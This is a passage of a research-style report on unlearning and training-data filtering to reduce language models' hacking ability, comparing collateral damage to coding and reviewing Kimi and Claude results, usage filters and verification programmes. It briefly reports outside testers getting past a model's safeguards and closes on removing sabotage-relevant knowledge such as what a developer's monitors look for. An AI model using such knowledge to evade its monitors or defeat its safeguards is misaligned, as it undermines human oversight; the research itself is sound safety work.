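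### Removing a few words or a whole skill

The loss of coding ability also depends on how much of each text a method targets. *Scrub It Out!* (2025) describes removing secrets such as passwords and e-mail addresses from models that had memorised them. Gradient ascent on 32 samples of code reduced Qwen2.5-Coder-7B's HumanEval pass rate from 61.1% to 40.7%. With an added constraint on retained code, the rate fell only to 48.5%. The paper's own method, which targets only the secret and trains normally on the code around it, gave a pass rate of 61.7%.

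RMU is not that precise. A developer could try to mark the dangerous parts first, but they are harder to find than a password, which an ordinary search tool can recognize by its form. The danger in a tutorial may come from the order of five steps that are harmless by themselves, and no existing search tool can detect that.

Unlearning some code can also impair a model's use of related code that it should retain. *What Was Once Learned May Need to Be Unlearned* (2026) describes making models forget outdated functions in programming libraries. In TensorFlow, a machine-learning library, gradient ascent reduced Qwen2.5-Coder's use of the old functions from 34.4% of cases to 0.5%, but the model's correct use of the new ones also fell, from 33.8% to 7.4%. Another method, GD, cut the use of old functions to 2.4% and raised correct use of the new ones to 55.1%. If GD stands for gradient difference,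 as it usually does in this field, the retain set probably explains the better result.

### Which way the missing programming tests bias the loss

These results only partly apply to hacking. Shan and colleagues had thousands of pieces of code in their retain set, whereas Li and colleagues used Wikipedia articles, so nothing in RMU's training specifically protected programming. That is a reason to expect more damage, but there are also reasons to expect less. A tutorial on network sniffing has less in common with a function that sorts a list than two Python functions have with each other. RMU also reacts strongly to particular words, and an exam question about malware contains several of them in a sentence or two, while a problem about sorting a list is unlikely to contain any.

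How much unlearning harms a model's coding probably depends on what the program is for. Code that manages memory, opens network connections or sets file permissions uses many terms that also appear in the forget set. College Computer Science scores probably understate the loss for programmers who write such code, because one wrong token can break a program and the exam would not show it. If someone mostly writes scripts to tidy spreadsheets, the loss is probably smaller than the large falls in Computer Security scores suggest.

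A developer could test this with little effort by giving a model the same two sets of programming problems before and after it unlearns hacking, and running the programs it writes. One set would contain general puzzles like those in HumanEval+, and the other would cover systems and network programming. If scores fell only on the second set, that would mean the forgetting had spread through vocabulary those topics share with hacking. If scores fell on both, unlearning would have damaged programming ability itself, and the College Computer Science score would have shown little of the damage.

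## How damage spreads from a forgotten subject to nearby ones

When a model unlearns a subject, it usually loses the most ability in that subject, less in neighbouring subjects and the least in distant ones. In the WMDP results, for example, the models lost far more in Computer Security than in College Computer Science. Researchers have since measured the spread on other subjects and partly succeeded in forecasting it from the texts alone.

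### Damage at three distances

In *PREUNLEARN*, Su, Shah and Le (2026) used a clustering program to sort Wikipedia passages into ten topics, then drew ten forget sets of 50 passages from each topic. They unlearned each of the 100 sets from Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B with three methods: gradient ascent, NPO, and UNDIAL, which trains a model on its own predictions after lowering the scores of the words it should forget. After each of the 600 runs, they measured the damage on the forgotten passages, on other passages about the same topic, and on passages about the other nine topics.

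Their main measure was perplexity, which is high when a model predicts a text badly. For a text of $n$ tokens,

$$\text{PPL} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n}\log p(x_t \mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1})\right)$$

where $p$ is the probability the model gives to each token after reading the earlier ones. A model with a perplexity of 10 is about as unsure of the next token as if it had to pick from ten equally likely ones. Su and colleagues divided the perplexity after unlearning by the perplexity before, so a ratio of 1 means no change. They also gave Llama multiple-choice questions about the passages before and after gradient ascent.

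| Llama-3.1-8B, gradient ascent | Perplexity ratio | Correct answers (%) | Drop (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forgotten passages | 5.20 | 61.4 → 52.1 | 9.3 |
| Same topic | 3.80 | 57.9 → 54.3 | 3.6 |
| Other topics | 2.42 | 59.0 → 56.2 | 2.9 |

The order was the same for both models and all three methods, but the size of the damage varied widely. Gradient ascent raised Qwen's perplexity on the forgotten passages almost thirteenfold. NPO and UNDIAL raised it by 5% to 65%, and this weaker forgetting partly explains why they caused little collateral damage.

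Llama still answered more than half the exam questions about the forgotten passages correctly, although its perplexity on them had risen fivefold. A model can evidently become much worse at predicting the wording of an article while retaining most of the article's facts. Exam scores fell only 0.7 of a point more on the same topic than on other topics. Most of the collateral loss in this test therefore looks like general damage, which is unsurprising for a method that uses no retain set.

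More aggressive unlearning does more damage everywhere, which makes raw losses hard to compare. Su and colleagues therefore divide the damage to a test text, $e$, by the damage to the forget set, $f$, and call the result the collateral damage ratio:

$$\rho = \frac{\log R_e}{\log R_f}$$

Here $R_e$ and $R_f$ are the perplexity ratios for the test text and the forget set. Suppose that unlearning raises a model's perplexity on hacking tutorials from 10 to 80 and on a networking manual from 10 to 20 (invented numbers). The manual's perplexity doubles once and the tutorials' doubles three times, so the ratio is 1/3. It would be 0 if the manual were unharmed and 1 if both perplexities had risen by the same factor. Llama's average perplexities under gradient ascent give a ratio of about 0.81 for the same topic and 0.54 for other topics, so by this measure unrelated articles were damaged more than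 half as much as the forgotten ones.

### Why neighbours lose more

A toy model shows how the damage travels. Suppose the model describes each text by two numbers and makes a prediction by multiplying them by two weights and adding the results. One step of gradient ascent on a forgotten text, $x_f$, adds some multiple $k$ of $x_f$ to the weights. The prediction for any other text, $x_q$, then changes by

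$$k\,(x_f \cdot x_q)$$

If $x_f$ is $(1, 0)$, the prediction for a text at $(0.8, 0.6)$ changes by $0.8k$, while the prediction for a text at $(0, 1)$ doesn't change. The update affects other texts only to the extent that the model represents them with the same features as the forgotten one. For simple linear models like this one, Dolgova and Stich (2026) proved in *Forgetting Has Neighbors* that the extra squared error on a retained example grows with the square of the dot product of its vector with $x_f$, apart from a term that shrinks as the training data grows.

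Few texts are likely to be as unrelated in a language model as the vectors $(1, 0)$ and $(0, 1)$, because they all share grammar and common vocabulary. *Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR) Ensures Robust and Non-Disruptive LLM Unlearning* (2025) reports that unlearning the sentence "The capital of France is Paris" disrupted a model's recall of other facts. The model's activations were very similar for different facts, so an update computed from them inevitably affected other facts too. This would also explain why gradient ascent hurt Llama's performance on unrelated Wikipedia articles.

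### Forecasting the damage from the texts

If damage depends on how close two texts are, a developer might be able to estimate it before unlearning anything. Su and colleagues tried this by training three standard statistical models to predict the collateral damage ratio from 80 features of each pair of forget set and test set, such as the length of the passages, the variety of their vocabulary and the distance between the two sets. They measured distance using a small separate model that turns each passage into a list of numbers, with similar lists for passages on similar topics.

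They set one topic aside for a final test. They trained statistical models on eight of the other nine topics and tested them on the ninth, repeating this until each had been the test topic once. The best statistical model in each case explained between 53% and 87% of the variation in damage, depending on the language model and the unlearning method. On the topic set aside for the final test, the best explained 58% to 89%.

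The last range slightly overstates the forecasts' accuracy, because it assumes a developer would know in advance which of the three statistical models to trust. The model that did best on the first nine topics would have explained between 50% and 87% of the variation on the tenth. For Qwen under gradient ascent, that model's figure fell from 87% on the first nine topics to 50% on the tenth. One reserved topic is also too few to show how accurate the forecasts would be on new topics in general.

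Su and colleagues suggest using the forecasts to rank possible forget sets by risk, so that a developer can test the riskiest ones first or add retain text where it is most needed. They report rank correlations as high as 0.93 for gradient ascent (1 is a perfect ordering), but another table in the same paper lists 0.54 for Llama with the same unlearning method and the same kind of test. If the lower figure applies, the ranking would often be wrong.

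Distance was the most informative single feature, and unlearning one set did less harm to another when the two were farther apart. *GONE* (2026) and *What Should LLMs Forget* (2026) also report more damage to retained facts closer to the forget set, with distance measured in the representations of the models being unlearned. But distance alone isn't enough, since for Llama under gradient ascent, distance and two closely related features gave a rank correlation of 0.43, compared with 0.54 for all 80 features.

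Developers cannot use these results to predict how much computer science a model will lose by unlearning hacking. Su and colleagues did not choose any of their ten topics to test knowledge of cybersecurity or programming, and they did not test RMU or any other method that works on activations. The closest thing to a forecast for hacking is Huu-Tien and colleagues' count of words shared between the WMDP forget sets and the harmless texts collected alongside them. The average overlap was 27.5% for computing and 20.8% for biology. This suggests that unlearning would harm general computer science more than general biology, but in Li and colleagues' results for Zephyr-7B under RMU, College Computer Science fell by one point and College Biology by five. Both changes are small enough to be sampling error.

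### Law, physics and economics

Li and colleagues also used RMU to remove three academic subjects from Zephyr-7B, with textbooks as the forget sets. For each, they tested the model on a neighbouring subject it was supposed to keep. The table gives MMLU scores in per cent.

| Subject removed | Its score | Neighbour | Neighbour's score | Neighbour's share of above-chance accuracy lost | All of MMLU |
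|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Law | 56.7 → 27.8 | Jurisprudence | 71.3 → 37.0 | 74% | 58.6 → 54.5 |
| Physics | 38.8 → 27.0 | Mathematics | 34.6 → 29.2 | 56% | 58.6 → 57.1 |
| Economics | 60.2 → 27.3 | Econometrics | 45.6 → 41.2 | 21% | 58.6 → 55.0 |

The loss in jurisprudence is far too large to be sampling error, even though the exam has only 108 questions. Econometrics fell by five questions out of 114, which could easily be sampling error. The mathematics result is harder to interpret. The fall of 5.4 points is small compared with 34.3, but Zephyr started less than ten points above random guessing, so it may have lost over half of the little mathematics it knew. The drop is also close to the limit of what sampling error could produce. Testing a model that was good at mathematics would give a much clearer answer.

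Econometrics, which is largely statistics, fits the idea that a subject survives if it is only a tool for the forgotten one, as mathematics is for physics and much of computer science is for hacking. The mathematics result is too uncertain to support that idea. The law result shows that RMU can also ruin a neighbouring subject in a field with no code in it, so the loss in Computer Security was not peculiar to computing.

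### Gaps that general tests miss

In the law experiment, the overall score fell by four points, and much of that drop was intended. Ko, Just and colleagues (2025), in *Probing Knowledge Holes in Unlearned LLMs*, looked for losses that an overall score can hide, using open questions instead of exams. They took the Zephyr-7B model that the WMDP team had released after RMU, picked keywords from 200 passages of the biology forget set, and had a language model write harmless questions around them. They removed invalid questions and any that could be answered from the forget passages, which left 105. Another language model graded the answers from 1 to 10.

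Unlearning lowered the average grade from 7.8 to 4.5, and 46% of the unlearned model's answers got the lowest grade, usually because they were incomplete or gibberish. The overall MMLU score fell from 58.5% to 57.4%. The unlearned model couldn't coherently explain, for example, how virology relates to other sciences such as medicine. Some of these losses may have been intended, since RMU also trained on parts of the biology corpus outside the 200 passages, and those parts could have covered some of the 105 questions.

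Ko and colleagues also trained a model to search for questions that the unlearned model would answer badly. It found a set of questions on which 98.7% of the unlearned model's answers got the lowest grade. The researchers kept only questions that had produced the worst possible answers, so this figure shows that the search worked but doesn't show that such failures are common.

Their attempts to repair the damage went badly. They used a different model, which had been trained with LLMU to unlearn harmful answers about subjects such as drugs and weapons. Training it on the questions it had failed fixed most of those gaps, but harmful answers returned in 10% of cases with ordinary training and in 90% when they trained it to match the original model's outputs. Next, they added the failed questions to the retain set and repeated the unlearning, for three rounds. Harmful answers stayed at zero,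 but after each round the search found new questions, and 87% to 95% of the model's answers to them got the lowest grade.

A model can also fail a harmless question because of what comes before it. Ling, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *RA²*, put a WMDP question before each MMLU question and graded only the answer to the second. A model treated with RMU scored 56.4% on MMLU normally and 29.4% with the hazardous question in front, so it lost most of its ability to answer ordinary questions. *BLUR* (2025), a benchmark built on overlap between forget and retain material, also reports that simply combining forget and retain questions causes models to fail. If hacking text has the same effect, a programmer who mentions an exploit early in a conversation could get worse help with ordinary code later on, and a test that asks each question separately wouldn't detect this.

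### Shared facts or an imprecise method

A model may lose ability in neighbouring subjects because they share facts with the forgotten one. A model that lacks knowledge of how a buffer overflow attack works can't fully explain how to prevent one, whatever unlearning method its developer used. Or the method may be imprecise and damage knowledge that the model could have kept. Better methods and better retain data can reduce damage from imprecision, but a developer can reduce the loss of shared facts only by removing less of the forgotten subject.

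The most direct way to tell the explanations apart is to train another model from scratch without the forget set. If that model can't answer a question either, the knowledge depended on the forget set. If it can and the unlearned model can't, the unlearning method did unnecessary damage. Dolgova and Stich made this comparison with image classifiers. After they deleted the digit 9 from a classifier of handwritten digits, its accuracy fell furthest below a retrained classifier's on the digits that look most like a 9, so the method caused that loss.

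*DUSK* (Jeung, Yoon and colleagues, 2025) builds the same comparison into a benchmark for language models. It uses five documents describing 120 invented professors. Sixty appear in every document, and each document has twelve more of its own. A model that unlearns one document should forget the twelve professors found only there but still know the shared sixty, because the other four documents describe them too. Most of the nine methods tested could remove the document's wording, but often couldn't remove the deeper knowledge without damaging what the model knew about the shared sixty. A model trained only on the other four documents would have learned about all sixty, so this loss too was avoidable.

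A different approach is to keep the facts and the method the same and change the model. In *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning*, Wybitul, Rudner and Schroeder de Witt (2026) trained six small language models on the same Wikipedia articles. For part of the training, they confined what some of the models learned from biology articles to a small set of weights, which made those models process biology more separately from everything else. They then had all six unlearn biology. At the same level of forgetting, the most separated models lost about a quarter as much on other subjects as the ordinary model did, with RMU and with a form of gradient ascent. The improvement was much smaller with another method.

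All six models were trained on the same articles, so the overlap in facts was identical and can't explain most of the ordinary model's loss under the first two methods. The result is weaker for close neighbours such as medicine and chemistry. In those subjects, the separated models again lost about a quarter as much as the ordinary model under gradient ascent, but there was no clear pattern under RMU, perhaps because the losses were too small to compare.

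Questions that share words with the forget set but no facts are another good test. In *Forget Narrowly, Retain Broadly*, Peleg, Singh and colleagues (2026) made a small Llama model forget the Challenger space shuttle disaster, then asked it how deep the Challenger Deep ocean trench is and how many seconds Usain Bolt took to run 100 metres. After gradient ascent with retain training, accuracy fell from 70% to 42% on questions with shared words and from 36% to 6% on questions with similar phrasing. After RMU, accuracy fell 14 points on the shared-word questions and only two on the similarly phrased ones. The RMU-trained model reacted to every capitalised "Challenger" but not to "challenger" in lower case.

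Much of this damage disappeared when Peleg and colleagues added similar questions to the retain set. With the first method, average accuracy on everything the model should have kept had fallen from 51.1% to 23.8%. With the added questions, it was 45.2%, and the model also forgot the disaster more thoroughly. With NPO, the model also forgot more but kept no more than before. With RMU, it failed to forget with either set of data, since it could still recall every fact under some wording of the question.

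For *RippleBench*, Rinberg, Shilov and colleagues (2025) wrote roughly 353,000 questions on Wikipedia topics at increasing distances from the WMDP biology questions, and tested eight unlearning methods on one Llama model. Accuracy generally recovered with distance, but each method had its own pattern of damage. The two methods they repeated on other models produced nearly the same patterns there. This suggests that the method matters more than the model, though some of the differences between methods could arise because they forgot different amounts. Ling and colleagues compared methods at matched levels of forgetting. Their own method moves the activations on text to be forgotten towards nearby activations on harmless text, whereas RMU moves them towards noise. When the hazardous question came before the MMLU question, their method scored 43.0% on MMLU, almost 14 points more than RMU.

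Imprecise unlearning therefore causes much of the damage in these experiments, which is consistent with the better results from methods that reduce gradient conflict. But the experiments involve biology, invented professors and a shuttle disaster, and hacking probably shares more facts with its neighbouring subjects than those topics do, because attackers and defenders study the same bugs. To find out how much of the Computer Security loss is unavoidable, a developer would have to train a model without hacking text and compare its knowledge of defence with that of an unlearned model that has the same WMDP-Cyber score.

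## What happened when frontier developers left cyber material out of training

Moonshot AI, a Chinese company, removed cybersecurity material from part of the training of Kimi K3.1 Pro, a large model it released in October 2026. The model still solved 81.0% of the tasks in Moonshot's internal test of writing exploits, which are programs that take advantage of a flaw in other software. A version trained with the material solved 90.5%, and the previous model, Kimi K3, solved 33.3%.

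Leaving material out of training avoids the damage that unlearning does to other abilities. It puts at risk only what the model would have learned from that material.

The effect of leaving out cyber material depends on which stage of training the developer changes. In pretraining, a model learns to predict a very large amount of text. Mid-training continues this on a smaller, more carefully chosen collection. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks in environments, set-ups where a program can check whether it succeeded, and training makes successful behaviour more likely.

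Filtering the pretraining text stops a model from reading about a subject. Removing cyber tasks from the later stages leaves the model with what it read in pretraining but gives it less practice at using it. A developer can also choose not to add hacking tasks, without searching for any that got in by accident. Moonshot removed cyber material from the later stages, while Anthropic says it never deliberately added any when it trained Claude Opus 5. The best-documented pretraining filters target biological and other weapons, not hacking.

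### Kimi K3.1 Pro with and without the cyber material

Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the model as Kimi K3 with far more post-training (the training that follows pretraining), including reinforcement learning on hundreds of kinds of task. As Moonshot scaled up this training, the model became steadily better at finding and exploiting security flaws, although nobody had set out to teach it this. According to Maier's *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (2026), the company traced the improvement to security content in its general mid-training data and to security tasks among its reinforcement-learning environments. It removed both before training the version it planned to publish, but kept the general coding tasks.

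The exploit test covers recently disclosed flaws in widely used software, such as the core of the Linux operating system. For each flaw, the model gets the source code, the compiled program and a short hint, and has three attempts to produce a working exploit. kv.by's *Moonshot AI выпустила ИИ-модель Kimi K3.1 Pro* lists four scores, including one for a rival model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. The last column shows how many tasks each score would represent if the test had 21.

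| Model | Score | Tasks solved out of 21 |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, cyber material kept | 90.5% | 19 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 85.7% | 18 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81.0% | 17 |
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% | 7 |

The number 21 is an inference from the scores. If each score is the share of tasks solved, a test with 200 or fewer tasks can produce all four scores only if its number of tasks is a multiple of 21. With 21 tasks, the drop after removing the cyber material would be two tasks, which could easily be luck. The test would need at least 63 tasks for the loss to be statistically significant, and with 63 it would be significant only if the model lost six tasks and gained none.

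The evidence for an improvement over Kimi K3 is much stronger. Even with only 21 tasks, and even if the released model failed as many as possible of the tasks Kimi K3 had solved, a split that uneven would happen by chance only about 3% of the time. The released model also kept 83% of the unfiltered version's improvement over Kimi K3 (47.7 of 57.2 points).

Allowing three attempts may hide part of the effect, if there is one. If all tasks are equally hard and attempts are independent, a model that solves 90.5% within three attempts would solve 54% on the first, and one that solves 81.0% would solve 43%. The difference would hardly matter to an attacker who can easily retry, but it would matter to one who has a single chance.

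Tests by an outside firm, Artificial Analysis, also show a large rise in hacking ability despite the removal. Franzen (2026) reports in *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* that the released model scored 64% on the firm's Cyber Index, up from 41% for Kimi K3, and 95% on a related test, up from 58%. Its score on Terminal-Bench 4.0, which tests programming through typed commands, rose from 13% to 67%. But its score rose by only two points on SciCode, a test of scientific programming, and by five on Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge. Hacking ability therefore improved alongside the ability to carry out long tasks, while the model's knowledge improved much less.

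### The unpublished cost to coding

The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* reports that Moonshot said K3.1 Pro retained general coding skills without the cyber material. Checking this would require comparing the coding scores of the model's two versions, but Moonshot appears to have published none for the version that kept the material.

The public scores compare the released model with other models. In Moonshot AI's own run of Terminal-Bench 4.0, it scored 65.7%, nearly the same as Claude Opus 5.5's 66.4%. On an internal test of long coding tasks, it scored 61.2%, up from Kimi K3's 55.95%. A model can evidently become very good at programming without the material that Moonshot removed. The model might still have been better at programming with that material, since a gain of 54 points from extra training would hide a loss of a few points.

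The source of the remaining exploit skill is also unclear. Moonshot reported removing material only from the later stages of training, so pretraining presumably included a good deal of security material, and reinforcement learning on ordinary code may have taught the model to apply it. The filter may also have missed some security tasks. We therefore can't conclude from the 81% that a model could learn to write exploits from harmless code alone.

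Kimi K3 may be an accidental example of a model that learned programming from data with little hacking in it. In a test published by NIST, the American standards agency, the model scored 32% on ExploitBench, which measures how far a model gets towards a working exploit. It beat the previous best open-weight model, GLM-5.2. Although it did well on general benchmarks, it was far behind the leading American models on ExploitBench.

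The US government's science adviser has accused Moonshot of training Kimi K3 on the outputs of an Anthropic model. The Decoder suggests that this could explain why Kimi K3 was weak at writing exploits. Anthropic's safety filters block advanced hacking requests, so the outputs would have contained a lot of programming and few exploits. The training set is disputed, and this explanation is a hypothesis. If the hypothesis is correct, leaving out exploits did keep Kimi K3 weak at writing them, but only until Moonshot gave the model more reinforcement learning three months later.

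### Claude Opus 4.7 and an attempt at selective reduction

Anthropic tried to limit Claude Opus 4.7's hacking ability while its coding improved. When it introduced the model in April 2026, it said it had experimented during training with ways to selectively reduce the model's cyber capabilities. It did not explain how, so the experiment may have involved filtering training data, changing reinforcement learning, or something else.

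| Test | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.7 |
|---|---|---|
| CyberGym (reproducing known flaws) | 73.8% | 73.1% |
| SWE-bench Pro (harder software engineering) | 53.4% | 64.3% |
| SWE-bench Verified (easier software engineering) | 80.8% | 87.6% |

The cyber score changed by only 0.7 of a point, which is within sampling error, while both coding scores rose substantially. The cyber score had room to rise too, because Claude Mythos Preview, a stronger model Anthropic had announced earlier that month, had scored 83.1%. If hacking usually improves along with coding, as it did in Kimi K3.1 Pro, the flat score suggests that Anthropic's attempt had some effect.

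However, Anthropic published no score for an Opus 4.7 trained without the attempted reduction. The model's general improvements may simply not have helped much on CyberGym. Like Moonshot's, the coding scores rule out a loss large enough to cancel the improvement, but not a smaller one. The result is encouraging for selective reduction, but it comes from a single cyber test.

### Claude Opus 5 finds flaws but completes fewer exploits

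Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, which the company released in July, states that Anthropic did not deliberately train the model on cybersecurity tasks. This is a weaker measure than Moonshot's removal, because Moonshot had not set out to teach hacking either and still found security tasks in its training mix when it looked.

Opus 5 became good at hacking anyway. The table compares it with its predecessor, Opus 4.8, and with Mythos 5, Anthropic's strongest model for cyber work at the time. For these tests, Anthropic switched off the safeguards that normally block hacking requests.

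| Test | Opus 4.8 | Opus 5 | Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OSS-Fuzz: targets with at least a crash | 38.5% | 79.4% | 80% |
| OSS-Fuzz: complete exploits | 0 | 4 | 13 |
| Firefox: attempts with at least partial success | 68.8% | 87.2% | 90.0% |
| Firefox: attempts with a complete exploit | 8.8% | 52.4% | 88.4% |
| ExploitBench: complete exploits | 2 | 99 | 132 |
| CyScenarioBench: challenges completed | 24.4% | 33.7% | 47.0% |

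The OSS-Fuzz test has about 830 targets from 228 open-source projects. The model has to find a flaw in the current version of a program without hints about where it is, and then show how much control the flaw gives an attacker. Opus 5 found flaws in nearly the same number of targets as Mythos 5, but took complete control in only 4 cases, compared with 13 for Mythos 5. These numbers are small, and if the two models succeeded on entirely different targets, two equally capable models would produce a split at least this uneven slightly less than 5% of the time.

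The Firefox test gives much firmer evidence of the gap. Each model made 250 attempts to turn known crashes in an older version of the browser into exploits, with some of the browser's usual defences missing. Of the attempts that made any progress, Mythos 5 completed 98%, Opus 5 completed 60% and Opus 4.8 completed 13%. Opus 5 made some progress nearly as often as Mythos 5 but was much less likely to finish the exploit.

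The size of the gap between Opus 5 and Mythos 5 depends on the test. Opus 5 completed 69% fewer exploits on OSS-Fuzz, 41% fewer on Firefox and 25% fewer on ExploitBench. But it still completed 99 exploits on ExploitBench, compared with two for its predecessor, so leaving cyber tasks out of training did not keep its exploit skill low.

### Whether the missing cyber training explains the gap

Opus 5 might write fewer exploits because it is weaker overall. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Nears Mythos 5 on Finding Bugs* reports that Anthropic sells Opus 5 as a cheaper alternative to Fable 5, which is the same underlying model as Mythos 5 with safeguards added. Comparing the coding scores of Opus 5 and Fable 5 is therefore a rough test of this explanation.

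Opus 5 and Fable 5 have very close programming scores. On SWE-bench Pro, Opus 5 scored 79.2% and Fable 5 scored 80%. On DeepSWE, which has longer programming tasks, they scored 68.8% and 69.7%. Opus 5 led 89.5% to 86.6% on a version of SWE-bench that covers nine programming languages. It also got a larger speed-up than Mythos 5 on the harder version of Anthropic's task of making language-model training run faster, though it did worse at building a compiler.

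A general weakness in programming therefore can't easily explain why Opus 5 completed 41% fewer Firefox exploits. The lack of cyber training is a plausible reason, and SecurityWeek reports that Anthropic presents the gap as deliberate. But the models may also differ in size and in many details of training. Testing a version of Opus 5 trained with cyber tasks would show whether the lack of cyber training caused the gap, but Anthropic has published no results from one.

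Practice at ordinary programming may also explain why models improved so much more readily at finding flaws than at finishing exploits. Software engineers look for bugs every day. A model that practises fixing code has to work out why a program fails, which is most of the skill needed to find a flaw an attacker could use. Turning that flaw into an exploit is specialised work that ordinary software development rarely requires, so a model gets less practice at it unless somebody supplies the tasks.

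Kimi K3.1 Pro doesn't fit this pattern well, since it solved 81% of its exploit tasks after Moonshot removed the cyber tasks it found from training. The model may have scored well because Moonshot's test gives it a hint and three attempts, whereas in OSS-Fuzz it has to find the flaw by itself. Moonshot's training data may also have contained more exploit practice after filtering than Anthropic's had to begin with. The two companies' tests are too different to choose between these explanations.

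A lag in writing exploits may also offer little protection to poorly defended organisations. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, tried an earlier version of Opus 5 on simulated computer networks with common weaknesses, such as outdated software and reused passwords, and no human defenders. Anthropic reports that the institute rated Opus 5 about as capable as Mythos 5 at this kind of attack. Opus 5 completed one network attack from start to finish in eight of ten attempts. On a better-defended network, it got one step further than any earlier model but completed fewer steps on average than Mythos 5.

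### Why filtering worked better for biology

Leaving material out has worked better in experiments on biological and other weapons, but those experiments involved a different stage of training and smaller models. In a 2025 study, Anthropic used a classifier to remove text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from pretraining data, then trained a model from scratch on the rest. The model's score on a test of harmful knowledge fell from 33.7% to 30.8%, while its useful abilities did not decline significantly.

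That is a drop of only 2.9 points, but the unfiltered model scored just 8.7 points above the chance level of 25%, so filtering removed a third of its above-chance accuracy. The study supports the claim that filtering can be selective. It is weaker evidence of how much hazardous knowledge a filter would remove from a strong model, because the model in the study had so little of that knowledge to begin with.

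*Deep Ignorance* reports a stronger effect. Filtering the pretraining text of its 6.9-billion-weight models removed much of the biological-threat knowledge that its tests measured, with no observed damage to unrelated abilities. The models also resisted relearning through 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens of text about biological threats. Unlearned models usually relearn far faster, as the repair experiments showed. The filtered models' slower relearning is good evidence that they lacked the knowledge and were not just failing to show it.

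However, the filtered models could still reason about dangerous information and use it when it appeared in their context, the text a model can read while it answers. A model with a search tool could look up the information that had been filtered out of its training data.

This finding helps explain the results for hacking. The most important facts in an exploit task are about the program under attack, and the model receives them in its context. In Moonshot's test, it had the source code, the compiled program and a hint. Filtering hacking tutorials out of the training data doesn't remove this information, and a model that is good at reading code can work out much of the rest.

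Software also lets a model correct its own mistakes. An agent can run a program, see what happened and try something else, and reinforcement learning can reward each success. An agent can't run laboratory experiments as easily, so missing knowledge of biology is harder to replace by trial and error. Much of what biologists know about dangerous pathogens also appears in specialised papers, whereas code and discussions of its bugs make up a large part of what any programming model has to learn from.

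These differences suggest that filtering would protect less against hacking even if a developer applied it to pretraining text, but nobody has published an experiment that shows how much less. To measure this, a developer would need to train a frontier model from scratch on text with the hacking material removed, give it the usual reinforcement learning on coding, and compare its coding and exploit scores with those of an otherwise identical model trained on unfiltered text. The existing results can't replace that experiment, because Kimi K3.1 Pro had its later training filtered, and the models in *Deep Ignorance* were small and had no extensive practice as agents.

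### Giving vetted users the full model

Because so much hacking skill accompanies coding skill, Anthropic relies on controlling who may use the hacking skill. It leaves the ability in Opus 5 and blocks requests to use it, whereas Li and colleagues had proposed giving ordinary customers an unlearned model. Blocking requests avoids damaging the model, and the company can change the rules without retraining.

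A simple detector first checks the model's internal activations on every request, then passes suspicious requests to a second language model, which helps decide whether to block the conversation. SecurityWeek reports that in Anthropic's own products, a blocked request goes to the older Opus 4.8 instead.

Anthropic lets every customer use Opus 5 to look for flaws in source code but blocks the same search in compiled programs. This favours defenders, because developers normally have the source code of their own software and attackers often don't. Anthropic also blocks exploit writing and penetration testing by default. Unlearning is poorly suited to separating permitted tasks from blocked ones, since both rely on much the same understanding of code, but a filter can take the user's request into account.

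Security professionals can apply to Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program, which removes the blocks on work such as researching and confirming flaws. Business customers can also apply for permission to run penetration tests. Anthropic restricts Mythos 5 more tightly, offering the public only the safeguarded version, Fable 5.

Blocking also interferes with ordinary work when the filter mistakes it for hacking. FrontierBench is a set of 74 difficult tasks in subjects such as biology, physics simulation and computer-aided design. Anthropic found that Fable 5's filters flagged 42% of the model's requests during this test, which affected 26% of its attempts. Opus 4.8 took over when the filters flagged a request. The looser filters on Opus 5 flagged 5% of requests and affected 4% of attempts.

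This could have lowered Fable 5's score a good deal. It scored 33.7%, against 44.4% for Opus 5 and 18.7% for Opus 4.8. If the affected attempts did only as well as Opus 4.8 usually does, Fable 5 would have averaged about 39% on the others, and the filters would account for about half of the gap between Fable 5 and Opus 5. To a user, the model would seem less capable, much as if the developer had removed some of its knowledge, but the developer can reverse the effect by adjusting the filter.

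The protection also depends on how hard the filter is to fool. Anthropic hired outside testers to attack the safeguards on an earlier version of Opus 5. One firm spent about 100 hours and completed one of the forbidden tasks, using a prompt written specifically for that task. Another spent about 16 hours without success, and a third made 150 automated attempts at each task and completed none. These results are good, but real attackers may have far more time.

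A company that publishes its model's weights can't rely on any of this, because users run the model on their own machines and can remove its filters. The News International's *Moonshot AI restricts open-weight hacking ability in new Kimi model* gives this as the reason to intervene in training instead. Moonshot said it aimed only to keep its open weights from extending the frontier of cyber capability. According to Maier, it also argued that open models help defenders inspect old software that rarely gets a security review.

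Further training could restore even the part of the skill that Moonshot may have removed. The company promised to publish the weights by 4 November, and anyone who has them can train the model on the kinds of security tasks that Moonshot left out. The resistance to relearning in *Deep Ignorance* came from filtering pretraining text, and Moonshot has reported no comparable filtering for Kimi K3.1 Pro.

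## What the cyber results predict for models that do machine-learning engineering

Nobody appears to have published an experiment that removes sabotage-relevant knowledge from a finished model and then tests the model on machine-learning work. Any prediction has to come from the cyber results, and it depends heavily on which result is used. RMU removed 40% to 64% of the models' above-chance accuracy in Computer Security but at most 16% in College Computer Science. Which of these is the better comparison depends on how close the removed knowledge is to what the machine-learning work requires.

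### Three kinds of sabotage-relevant knowledge

Some of the knowledge consists of facts about one developer's own safeguards and tests, such as which evaluations it runs and what its monitors look for. These details are choices that differ between companies, and an engineer who is making a training program run faster has little use for them. They resemble the password to a particular server more than skill at breaking into servers. When researchers made a model forget memorised passwords, targeting only the secrets did no measurable harm to its programming, whereas gradient ascent on the whole code samples did a lot. Removing safeguard facts might therefore do almost no harm to a model's engineering ability, if the developer can mark those facts precisely.

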